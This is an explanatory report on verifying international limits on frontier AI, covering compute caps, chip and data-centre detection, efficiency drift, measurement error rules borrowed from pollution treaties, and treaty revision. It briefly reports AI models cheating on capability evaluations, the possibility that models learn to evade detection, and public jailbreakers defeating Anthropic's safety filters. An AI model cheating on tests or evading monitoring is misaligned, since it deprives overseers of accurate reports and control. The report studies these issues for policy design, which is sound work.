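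New chips are also fairly easy to track, because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three companies make the specialised memory and ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced manufacturing machines. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that states could follow each chip from the factory to a monitored site. However, they assess only technical feasibility and leave out legal obstacles, sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other.

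The chips already in circulation are the bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think more research could identify many of the other owners but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and located data centres holding 15% of the chips.

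Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, a program examining satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four smaller ones. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's description of each size with the time a site that size would need, at 50% utilisation, to reach the lowest and highest proposed caps.

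| H100s at the site | What an observer could see | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling units | 8 months | 640 years |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those on hotels and hospitals | 23 days | 64 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling equipment, unusual for a building of that size | 2.3 days | 6.4 years |
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 6 hours | 8 months |

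A hidden site with 1,000 chips could exceed the lower cap in about three weeks, and a satellite would probably not distinguish it from an ordinary building. To exceed the higher cap within a year, a state would have to hide tens of thousands of chips. The higher cap is therefore much easier to verify, but it would permit training runs a thousand times as large as the lower cap allows.

These figures could be too high or too low. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten think a state that disguised a site might hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart also warn that developers could spread one training run across many smaller sites.

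### The same compute buys more every year

A fixed cap on training compute does not keep capability fixed, because researchers keep finding better algorithms and data that produce more capability from the same compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years a cap of *K* permits a capability that would have needed *K* × *g*^*t* at the start.

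Estimates of *g* vary widely. The best-known figure, about 3, comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that used data from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pre-training, the first and usually longest stage. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a several-fold fall each year, possibly tenfold or more, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later stages of training and gives a range of 16 to 60.

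The table applies these rates to a cap of 10^24 FLOP, taking "several times" to mean 6. The last column shows the cap that would be needed after two years to keep the permitted capability from rising above its starting level.

| Yearly efficiency gain | What the fixed cap is worth after two years | Cap needed to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
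| 16 times | 2.6 × 10^26 | 3.9 × 10^21 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^20 |

At 16 times or more, the required cap falls below 10^22 within two years, so inspectors would have to control runs that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored. The highest result in the middle column is 400 times the lowest.

The highest rates are open to doubt. Newer models may score better partly because their developers optimised them for the tests or let them reason for longer, neither of which makes training more efficient. In online discussion of the MIRI estimate, one critic called 16 to 26 a reasonable, though perhaps slightly high, estimate of how fast the cost of reaching a given test score is falling. MIRI also campaigns for strict limits. Fast efficiency gains strengthen the case for acting soon, though they make a simple cap look weaker.

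All these rates come from years when nobody restricted research or compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* points out that some innovations show their full benefit only in very large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improved efficiency by a factor of 10 to 50 at large scale, while some other changes helped little. Under a strict cap, researchers could not test ideas at that scale, which might slow progress. They would also have a stronger reason to look for efficiency gains, which could speed progress up. No country has imposed such a cap, so there are no data on which effect would be larger.

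Scher and colleagues would try to stop the drift by also banning research that makes frontier models more capable. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to monitor them. This loses much of the proxy's advantage, because inspectors can't count ideas the way they can count chips.

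Whether a threshold should fall or rise over time depends on its purpose. A cap meant to prevent a fixed level of danger has to fall as training becomes more efficient. The European threshold is meant to identify models that match the most advanced ones, so there is pressure to raise it as those improve. France and Germany have asked for a higher number, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 within months.

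Extra compute may also make less difference over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that returns to compute diminish so strongly that models trained on small budgets will approach the best ones. If this is right, a cap on training compute will eventually do little to separate dangerous models from the rest.

### Reinforcement learning, inference and distillation

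After pre-training, developers often use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that teaching a model to benefit from longer reasoning can take very little extra data and compute. A small increase in the FLOP count can therefore make a model much more capable. Reinforcement learning is also easier to spread over several sites than pre-training, because the machines exchange updates less often.

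Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another adds 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, 2% of the original compute. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute. The second company is far below that threshold. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the same run would use ten times the limit for further training if the model predated the agreement.

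A model can also do better without more training compute if its user increases inference compute, the computation that a finished model performs when it answers. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts (1 − 0.98^100). The user needs a way to recognise the right answer, which is easy for some tasks, such as breaking into a computer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 if it can try repeatedly and reason for longer.

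Drafters could also limit inference. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, proposes limits of 10^27 FLOP for training and 10^20 FLOP per second for inference. But inference consists of vast numbers of small jobs, many of them private. Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling it and finds that 15 build on technology already in commercial use, but that none is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. The ratings are largely one researcher's judgement, but they are discouraging for a treaty because its parties are states.

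Distillation also weakens the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student gains some of the teacher's abilities without the expense of developing them from scratch. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that for models of up to 14 billion parameters, distillation typically works better than reinforcement learning and costs much less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly push the most advanced capabilities further. A cap on new models would restrict the supply of better teachers, but developers could still distill from existing ones.

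The compute total then depends heavily on the treaty's counting rule. If a developer trains a student model with 10^24 FLOP and another company trained the teacher with 5 × 10^25, the Commission's method leaves out the teacher's training and gives a total of about 10^24. *Keep the Future Human* includes it, for a total of 5.1 × 10^25. Including the teacher's training reflects the student's capability better, but a developer that uses a rival's model as the teacher may not know how much compute the rival used.

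### Is a countable proxy better than a valid measure?

Supporters of compute limits can concede these weaknesses and still prefer compute to any alternative. The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but considers it the most suitable criterion at present. Ansari thinks thresholds remain useful for deciding which models to examine, but not as the whole of a regime. Supporters can argue that a treaty needs a number both sides can agree on when one accuses the other. A limit on dangerous capability would be closer to what governments care about, but a state could dispute every test result by pointing to the harness, the scoring rule or the choice of tasks. With compute, the parties can at least agree on a formula and inspect the chips, and they can revise the number if they know how quickly it stops tracking capability.

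This argument is strong for declared data centres, where an error of about 30% matters little if prohibited runs are many times larger than permitted ones. It is weaker for hidden sites, especially under a low cap. It also assumes that the drift is known, but estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year.

A cap on training compute would also reward AI developers for getting more capability from each operation, since they could then reach the same capability while obeying the cap. The Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs did not have this problem. A tonne of CFC-12 destroyed as much ozone after the treaty as before it, so a producer could not obey the limit and do the same damage with fewer tonnes.

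The parties could try to measure the drift while the treaty is in force. Scher and colleagues would have inspectors monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and evaluate the resulting models, partly to find out how much capability a given amount of compute produces. These evaluations would have the same faults as other capability tests, but an error in them would not by itself put a state in breach. It would distort the next revision of the cap.

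## How can a limit be written when the measurement has a known error?

Inspectors could estimate the compute of a declared training run to within about 30%, whereas estimates of a model's time horizon can be wrong by much more. A treaty can still set a numerical limit on either, but it has to specify which readings count as a breach, who has to prove it and what happens when the measuring method changes.

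### False alarms and missed breaches

Suppose again that Norland may discharge at most 100 tonnes of salt a year. Inspectors take one reading, with a random error whose standard deviation is 10 tonnes, so about two-thirds of readings fall within 10 tonnes of the true figure. The inspectors could raise a false alarm by accusing Norland when it has complied, or miss a breach by clearing it when it has exceeded the limit.

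The table shows how often each mistake would happen if Norland really discharged 95 tonnes (legal) or 120 tonnes (illegal). The last two columns assume a more precise instrument, with a standard deviation of 5 tonnes.

| Inspectors accuse if the reading is above | False alarm at 95 tonnes | Missed breach at 120 tonnes | False alarm, better instrument | Missed breach, better instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
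| 100 | 31% | 2% | 16% | Under 0.01% |
| 110 | 7% | 16% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 120 | 0.6% | 50% | Under 0.01% | 50% |

With either instrument, inspectors who accuse less readily raise fewer false alarms but miss more breaches. They need a more precise measurement to reduce both kinds of error at once.

The proportion of accusations that are false also depends on how many countries cheat. Suppose 40 countries have this limit, and 38 of them discharge 95 tonnes while two discharge 120. If inspectors use the first instrument and accuse every country that it measures above 110 tonnes, they will on average make 2.5 false accusations and 1.7 correct ones. About 60% of the accusations will be false, although the inspectors wrongly accuse only 7% of the countries that comply.

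### Who gets the benefit of the doubt?

Engineers have the same problem when they test whether a product meets its specification. The international guide on such decisions, JCGM 106, describes three decision rules (*Evaluation of measurement data*, 2012, published by OIML, the intergovernmental organisation that harmonises rules for measuring instruments). Two of the rules use a guard band, which is a margin between the legal limit and the cutoff used to judge the measured value. The table applies the rules to Norland, with the less precise instrument and a guard band of two standard deviations.

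| Rule | Norland passes if the reading is | Who bears the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 100 or less | Both sides |
| Guarded acceptance | 80 or less | Norland |
| Guarded rejection | 120 or less | The other parties |

Under simple acceptance, a verdict based on a reading very close to the limit has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Parties that use this rule therefore usually agree on a maximum measurement error. The European Commission similarly allows an error of up to 30% in estimates of training compute.

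Guarded acceptance leaves at most a 2.3% chance that a state which passes is in breach, if the errors follow the usual bell curve. But Norland has to stay well below its legal limit. If it halves the measurement error, the guard band shrinks to 10 tonnes and it passes with a reading of 90, so it has a reason to measure better. Guarded rejection has the opposite effect, because a larger error lets Norland discharge more before anyone can accuse it.

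Guarded rejection is appropriate when a false accusation would be serious. OIML gives the example of police radar with a standard error of 2%. Officers who want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded 100 km/h should wait for a reading of 107 km/h. The test-ban understanding about "slight" breaches also gave states some tolerance, but did not quantify it.

Another of the guide's examples shows that guarded acceptance can reject good items. A factory makes 100 resistors, of which 10 are faulty. An inspection with a narrow guard band lets only one faulty resistor through, but seven of the 16 it rejects are good. The guide treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision because it depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake.

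A treaty can also set different standards of evidence for different consequences. A laboratory that screens farm animals for a banned steroid treats a sample as suspect when it is 95% sure the level is too high, then runs a second test to confirm the result. A treaty could similarly let states demand consultations on moderate evidence but require stronger evidence before they take countermeasures.

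The guide assumes that the quantity has "an essentially unique true value" and that testers have already corrected for known systematic errors, but emission inventories often contain uncorrected biases. States can partly avoid this problem by limiting the change in emissions instead of their level.

### Why a percentage cut can survive a poor inventory

Suppose Norland's reported emissions fall from 100 to 70, and each figure has an error of 10%, or 10 units in the first year and 7 in the second. If *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two errors and *r* is the correlation between them, the error in the cut is

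*u* = √(*u*₁² + *u*₂² − 2*ru*₁*u*₂).

The correlation is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If Norland makes unrelated mistakes in the two years, the error is √(100 + 49) = 12.2, so the cut is 30 ± 12.2. If it uses the same doubtful emission factors both times, the correlation might be 0.9. The error is then √(100 + 49 − 126) = 4.8 and the cut is 30 ± 4.8, even though the annual figures are no more accurate.

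Correlation between the errors helps a percentage cut even more than a cut in tonnes. The error in Norland's 30% is about 9.9 percentage points if the errors are independent and 3.1 points if their correlation is 0.9. If the correlation is 1, the error in the percentage disappears, although the error in tonnes is still 3 units. In that case, the 1985 sulphur target could still work with a biased inventory.

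This matters in practice if the treaty has a guard band. If Norland had to show a cut of at least 30% after allowing for one standard error, it would need to report a cut of about 39% with independent errors but only 33% with correlated ones.

### Undershooting and verification time

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions for 2008 to 2012, mostly relative to 1990. In *Comparison of preparatory signal analysis techniques*, Jonas, Gusti and colleagues (2008) point out that the Protocol required states to monitor the uncertainty in their inventories but did not regulate it. Most of these countries had promised a change about as large as the uncertainty in their total emissions. The paper compares six ways of taking that uncertainty into account.

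One is the verification time, the time it takes for the change in emissions to exceed the uncertainty. If emissions fall in a straight line, the verification time is

*T* = *L* × ρ / (δ(1 + ρ)),

where *L* is the number of years between the base year and the target year, δ the promised cut and ρ the relative uncertainty. For a country that promised an 8% cut between 1990 and 2010 and has an uncertainty of 15%, this gives 20 × 0.15 / (0.08 × 1.15), or about 33 years. Nobody could confirm the cut in this sense until about 2023. With an uncertainty of 5%, it would take 12 years. For the cut to be detectable by 2010, the uncertainty would have to be below 8.7%, and Jonas and colleagues report that the European Union members with estimates tended to have uncertainties of 5 to 10% or more.

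By this standard, a freeze on emissions is detectable only if the uncertainty is zero, so the 1988 agreement to hold nitrogen oxide emissions at 1987 levels would have failed. The standard is strict because it ignores the correlation between errors in different years. That correlation makes a change in emissions easier to measure than their level.

Undershooting takes the correlation into account. A country has to report emissions far enough below its target to keep the risk that it has really missed the target to an agreed level, α. Its reported emissions, as a fraction of those in the base year, may be at most

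(1 − δ) × (1 − *a*) / (1 + *a*), where *a* = (1 − 2α)(1 − *r*)ρ.

With the same 8% target and 15% uncertainty, an accepted risk of 10% and a correlation of 0.75 (which Jonas and colleagues consider typical), *a* is 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.03. The country then has to report a cut of 13.4% instead of 8%. If the errors were independent, it would have to report almost 28%. If the parties accepted a 50% risk, *a* would be zero and the country would need no extra cut, which is equivalent to simple acceptance.

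A stricter method combines the two ideas and requires the cut to be detectable by the target year. With 15% uncertainty, the 8% target becomes 13% even if the parties accept a 50% risk of missing it.

Jonas and colleagues identify political problems with their own methods. Governments had settled the Kyoto targets by bargaining, and the combined method would in effect nullify what they had agreed. Undershooting adds a similar number of points to every Kyoto target, so it preserves differences between targets that had no scientific basis. Jonas and colleagues find no single best technique and recommend setting future targets by a common rule. They also expect the uncertainty to matter less as governments promise deeper cuts. The undershooting formula supports this, since the assumptions that raise an 8% target to 13.4% raise a 50% target only to about 53%.

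### When the measuring method changes

The correlation between errors falls if a country changes its method between the two years. Kyoto's rules dealt with this only in part. Expert teams reviewed each inventory and could calculate an adjustment if a government left out a source or departed from the agreed methods and did not correct the problem. The adjustments were deliberately conservative, tending to raise the emissions estimates for the years when the limit applied and lower those for the base year, so a government gained nothing by leaving gaps.

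However, after an initial review, the rules converted each country's percentage target into a fixed number of tonnes. Suppose Norland reported 100 tonnes for the base year and had to cut its emissions by 8%, so its limit became 92 tonnes. Its scientists later discover a source that adds 5% to every year's total. The corrected figures are 105 tonnes in the base year and, say, 95 now. Norland has cut its emissions by 9.5%, more than it promised, but it has exceeded its limit. A fixed limit therefore gives a government a reason not to look for missing sources.

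The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999, a later treaty under the acid rain convention, had a similar problem. It set national ceilings, in tonnes, on 2010 emissions of sulphur, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants. Diesel cars were particularly difficult because many emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than regulators had expected from the official tests. When governments corrected their estimates, their reported emissions rose closer to their ceilings or above them.

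In 2012 the parties agreed on a remedy, on the principle that better inventory methods "should not put a Party at a disadvantage" in meeting its commitments (UNECE, *Adjustments under the Gothenburg Protocol to emission reduction commitments or to inventories*, 2012). A party may apply to adjust its inventory or its commitment in "extraordinary circumstances", which include newly recognised sources and emission factors or methods that differ significantly from those behind the original commitment, according to *Adjustments under the Gothenburg Protocol*, a page by CEIP, the convention's centre for emission inventories. Experts review each application. UNECE's *Provisional Application of Amendment to the Protocol* (2012) records that several governments wanted to use the procedure immediately for their 2010 ceilings, so the parties began applying it before the amendment was in force. UNECE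 (2014) later noted recommendations to make the reviews more transparent and consistent, and asked for more guidance.

Suppose Norland's ceiling is 100 tonnes, and its old method put emissions at 95 but its new one puts them at 110. If the reviewers approve an adjustment of 15, the total counted against the ceiling is again 95. This protects a country that could not have foreseen the error and removes its reason to hide better data. But Norland still emits 110 tonnes, so the parties have to decide whether to tolerate the excess or negotiate a lower limit.

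The 2012 amendment also introduced percentage cuts from 2005 levels, which apply from 2020. It entered into force in October 2019 and was the first binding agreement to require cuts in fine particles (PM2.5) (IISD, 2019). Countries that have joined only the original protocol still have to meet the old ceilings, as CEIP's *Technical Guidance for Emissions Inventory Adjustments* explains.

Percentages have not solved the problem for fine particles, because some countries include condensable particles in their inventories and others leave them out. In wood stove smoke, for example, these particles form from vapours as the smoke cools. Testers who sample the hot flue gas miss them. Testers who dilute and cool the smoke first catch them, and can get a result several times as high.

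In a hypothetical country, traffic and industry emitted 60 units of fine particles in 2005 and 30 in 2020. In each year, wood stoves emitted 20 units if condensables are excluded, or 60 if they are included.

| What the inventory includes | 2005 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No condensables | 80 | 50 | 37.5% cut |
| Condensables in both years | 120 | 90 | 25% cut |
| Condensables in 2020 only | 80 | 90 | 12.5% rise |

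If the country had promised a 30% cut, it would comply under the first method but not the second, even though both methods are consistent over time. The bias does not cancel because the missing particles come only from stoves, whose share of the total has grown.

The argument for including condensables is that people breathe them, and the protocol's objective includes protecting human health, which UNECE (2022) cites as a legal basis for reviewing the protocol. The objections are that data on stove emissions are still poor and that countries that burn a lot of wood would find their commitments harder to meet. The parties are now revising the protocol. In December, Pollution Online (2025) reported that the convention's governing body had asked for more work on the technical annexes and still regarded emission reduction commitments as the "cornerstone" of the revised text. Those commitments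 will be comparable between countries only if every country counts condensables the same way.

### A 24-hour cap on AI models

Suppose a treaty prohibited AI models with a 50% time horizon above 24 hours. The table applies three burdens of proof to METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol. The estimates differ only in how they treat runs where the model cheated, which METR's usual rule counts as failures. A side has proved its case if the whole 95% interval is on its side of the 24-hour cap.

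| Treatment of cheating | Estimate in hours | Best estimate decides | Accuser must prove a breach | Developer must prove compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 (5 to 40) | Complies | Not proved | Not proved |
| Discard the run | 71 (13 to 11,400) | Breach | Not proved | Not proved |
| Count as success | Over 270 | Breach | No reliable interval | Not proved |

If the limit is applied to the best estimate, whether Sol is legal depends on the scoring rule. If one side must prove its case, that side loses under every scoring rule, so Sol is legal when the accuser must prove a violation and illegal when the developer must prove compliance.

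The result also depends on how much confidence the treaty requires. If the error above the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, fitted to the top of the interval, Sol's true horizon under the usual rule has about a 12% chance of exceeding 24 hours. The developer would then satisfy a treaty that required 80% confidence but not one that required 95%.

The burden of proof would not change the result for a less capable model. METR estimated the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. Even the top of that interval is under six hours, so the model would pass either way.

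Guard bands show how wide the disputed range would be. The top of Sol's interval under the usual rule is 3.5 times the estimate, and the bottom is the estimate divided by 2.3. If other models had the same proportional error, a developer could prove compliance only with an estimate below about 6.8 hours, and an accuser could prove a breach only with an estimate above about 54 hours. The upper figure is eight times the lower, or three doublings, so if horizons doubled every four months, the best models would spend about a year in the range where neither side could prove its case.

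A guard band could not cover the disagreement about cheating. The three rules define success differently, so the horizon has no single true value until the parties choose a rule. They would also have to choose the harness, the tasks and the success rate.

The parties could also borrow the idea of a percentage cut and limit a model's horizon relative to that of an agreed reference model, tested in the same way. Suppose each estimate has a factor-of-two error. If the errors are independent, the ratio of the two horizons has an error of a factor of 2.7. If their correlation is 0.9 on a logarithmic scale, the ratio's error falls to a factor of 1.4. Mistakes in the human completion times would largely cancel, as they do in a trend, but the error from a way of cheating that only the newer model had discovered would remain. A relative limit would control how fast capability grows, but it would not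 show what level is dangerous.

### When a developer cannot rule it out

Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that require stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated capability. In practice, some treat a threshold as reached when they cannot rule it out, which is a form of guarded acceptance. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore tightened security around the model and added filters that block dangerous requests. OpenAI took the same approach to biological risks with its ChatGPT agent that July.

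This rule reduces missed breaches but increases false alarms. Some models will have safeguards they do not need, which cost money and can obstruct legitimate work. Anthropic's researchers reported in early 2025 that one set of filters increased the computation needed to run a model by about 24% and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests.

The rule also takes effect before models reach the threshold. Under the 24-hour cap, a developer that had to rule out a breach would reach its practical limit at 6.8 hours. With horizons doubling every four months, that would happen about seven months before its models reached 24 hours. More precise tests would shorten this period, so the developer would have a reason to pay for them.

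The rule can also become impossible to satisfy. No failed test proves that an ability is absent, so a developer that insists on strict proof may end up treating every new model as dangerous, and the threshold will no longer distinguish between them. Evaluators avoid this by relying on judgement, as METR did when it concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, the highest level in the company's framework. METR focused on capability because it considers this the main limit on catastrophic loss of control by current models. It warned that if future models show much less misbehaviour, they may have learned to evade detection, and that checking this would require deep access to a developer's internal systems.

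A company can adopt this rule more easily than a state can. If the company is wrong, it has added unnecessary safeguards, which it can remove. A state that could not rule out a breach of a binding cap could face countermeasures even though it had complied. Drafters could reduce that risk by requiring lighter measures when a breach is uncertain, such as stronger security and an outside inspection, and allowing countermeasures only after a breach is proven. They would also have to say who decides whether the evidence rules out a breach, because under a company's own framework the company decides.

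## How can a treaty correct its own numbers?

Even if a treaty allows for measurement error, its limit may prove too high or too low. Governments then need a legal way to change it. An amendment normally binds only the states that accept it, so if drafters want a new limit to bind every party, they have to provide for that in the original text.

### New protocols, amendments and adjustments

Governments in the acid rain treaty changed their sulphur limits by negotiating new protocols, and nine years passed between the first and the second. Amending an existing protocol isn't necessarily faster. The 2012 amendment to the Gothenburg Protocol took more than seven years to enter into force.

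The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has a quicker procedure. Its parties must review their limits at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. They may then adjust the size and timing of the cuts for chemicals already on the treaty's lists, and the weights that express how much ozone each chemical destroys. The treaty's secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that votes on it. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting.

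An adjustment normally takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies governments of it, and it binds every party, including those that voted against it. All parties consented to this procedure when they joined, so no new ratification is necessary. Adding a chemical to the lists, however, requires an amendment, which binds only the governments that ratify it.

The procedure has worked quickly by the standards of treaties. In November 1992 the parties moved the deadline for industrialised countries to end CFC consumption from 2000 to 1996. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the 1992 adjustments bound all parties from 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting. The United Nations' notice to governments, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996), lists 5 August 1996 as the date on which adjustments adopted on 7 December 1995 take effect,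 a gap of eight months.

The original text also made one of its limits conditional. The 50% cut in CFCs was to apply from 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, accounting for at least two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise in light of the scientific review. Opponents therefore had to win a vote to stop the cut, and parties with just over a third of consumption could block them.

### Expiry and withdrawal

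Some treaties end on a fixed date unless the parties renew them. *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts that the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons, had no time limit in the first American draft of 1965 or the first Soviet draft of 1967. American officials expected countries without nuclear weapons to object, and hoped that a review conference after five years would satisfy them. It did not, and the final text required a conference 25 years after the treaty took effect to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further period.

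Some developing countries claimed that, under that clause, the treaty would expire in 1995. Graham, in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty*, used the text and negotiating history to dispute this. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Experience with the treaty may have persuaded them, but American pressure may have too. *A subtle call to greatness* treats the extension as a case of American foreign policy at a time when the United States had no rival.

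A state may also be able to leave a treaty by giving notice. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons why such a clause might persuade more states to join. A government knows it can withdraw if circumstances change or other members leave, and a long notice period stops the others from leaving suddenly to gain an advantage.

Notice periods for leaving a treaty vary. The Paris Agreement allowed no withdrawal for its first three years and requires a year's notice after that. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, required two years' notice, and one country's notice ended the treaty for everyone. Japan gave notice in 1934, and by the end of 1936 the treaty no longer bound any of its five members.

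### Trusting that a question will come up again

A procedure for revision can also affect how much evidence governments demand at the start. In *Dependable Dynamism* (2002), the environmental policy scholar Noelle Eckley drew on interviews about the negotiation of three air pollution protocols. She found that states accepted weaker evidence when they trusted the parties to return to a question they had deferred.

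A government that doubts the evidence has to fight a final decision immediately, but it can let the doubtful point go if the parties will return to the question in a few years. For example, the acid rain convention's 1998 protocol on persistent organic pollutants, a group of toxic chemicals that break down slowly, allowed some uses of the insecticide lindane but required the parties to reassess them within two years of the protocol's entry into force. Governments that wanted a complete ban and governments that wanted to keep using lindane could both accept that.

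Interviews are a good way to find out why negotiators think they agreed, since official records seldom give the real reasons. But interviews are weaker evidence of what caused the agreement. People may remember a negotiation as more reasonable than it was, and their accounts cannot show whether the talks would have failed without the promise of review. All three cases also ended in a protocol, so to test the argument, a researcher would need to include negotiations that failed and check whether governments in those had less trust that the parties would return to deferred questions.

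This kind of trust probably depends on experience. By the mid-1990s the governments in the acid rain treaty had replaced one sulphur limit with a better-founded one, and many of the same officials met year after year. A new body for AI would have no such record, so drafters would have to rely more on fixed dates and voting rules.

### Why states limit how long an agreement lasts

*The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos, 2020) analysed a random sample of treaties and found that the typical one has a finite duration. So do just over half of the environmental agreements and more than 80% of the economic ones.

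Koremenos offered an explanation in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). In her model, states know that an agreement will benefit them, but they learn how the benefits will be divided only as they gain experience with it. The more uncertain they are about the division, the more they gain from agreeing for a limited time and renegotiating afterwards. The model also includes "noise", meaning changes in the results that the agreement did not cause. Noise makes renegotiation less valuable because it makes it harder to learn how the agreement is working.

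An invented example shows how much noise can matter. An agreement brings Norland and Sudland a joint gain of 20 a year. Norland's share is either 4 or 16, but neither country knows which, and the weather makes each year's result vary. After five years they average Norland's results and conclude that its share is 16 if the average is above 10, or 4 if it is below. If a single year typically varies by 3, the average varies by about 1.3, and they will almost never be wrong. If a single year varies by 12, the average varies by 5.4, and they will be wrong 13% of the time. They would need about 20 years of results to reduce that to 1%.

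*Contracting around International Uncertainty*, a later paper by Koremenos, tested a related theory on a random sample of agreements. It found that states were more likely to choose a finite duration when they faced more uncertainty and disliked risk more, and less likely when a finite duration was more burdensome. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that the legal and institutional setting in which states negotiate also significantly affects their choice.

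A fixed term may also make the first agreement easier to reach. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without one took twice as long to negotiate. States bargain harder over terms they expect to be permanent. Adding an end date might not halve the time, though, because the treaties that states make permanent may also be harder to negotiate. The paper also warns that negotiators may be trading durability for speed.

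### When should governments relax a cap on AI?

Most proposals to limit frontier AI assume that the limits will end, but few explain when. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) addresses this question for a treaty that caps training compute. Finke surveyed earlier agreements on arms, the climate and the ozone layer and found that none specifies conditions under which the whole treaty ends. Their exit terms mainly cover a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose.

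Finke imagines that China and the members of NATO have signed, while some states outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI. The signatories cannot switch off one another's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. A "relaxation condition" is a condition that, once met, allows the parties to raise the cap. Finke proposes four criteria for a good one:

- Accuracy: the condition is met only when the risks have really been dealt with, even if companies try to meet it without making AI safer.
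- Verifiability: everyone can tell whether it has been met.
- Sovereignty: a state keeps a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
- Precedent: similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

The table gives Finke's ratings.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
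| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events (individual withdrawal) | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement, and Finke's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, not medium. Still, none of the conditions scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI has become safer. A council of experts could assess the danger directly, but governments might reject its conclusions because they are more or less cautious than the council or weigh job losses against catastrophes differently.

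A treaty could state exactly how many hours of testing an AI system must withstand, and everyone could verify the result, but the system might still fail once many more people attacked it. Finke considers a condition based on Anthropic's trial of filters meant to block dangerous requests. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking the system, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When Anthropic opened a challenge to the public, several people defeated every test case within five days.

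Counting AI-related incidents has different weaknesses. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents deliberately, and a period with few incidents under the cap would provide little evidence about what would happen without it.

Finke puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This order assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably give more weight to verifiability and precedent.

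### Five years, a new body and four months' notice

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time a new organisation would propose the relaxation conditions, which must cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The conditions would need the parties' approval. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

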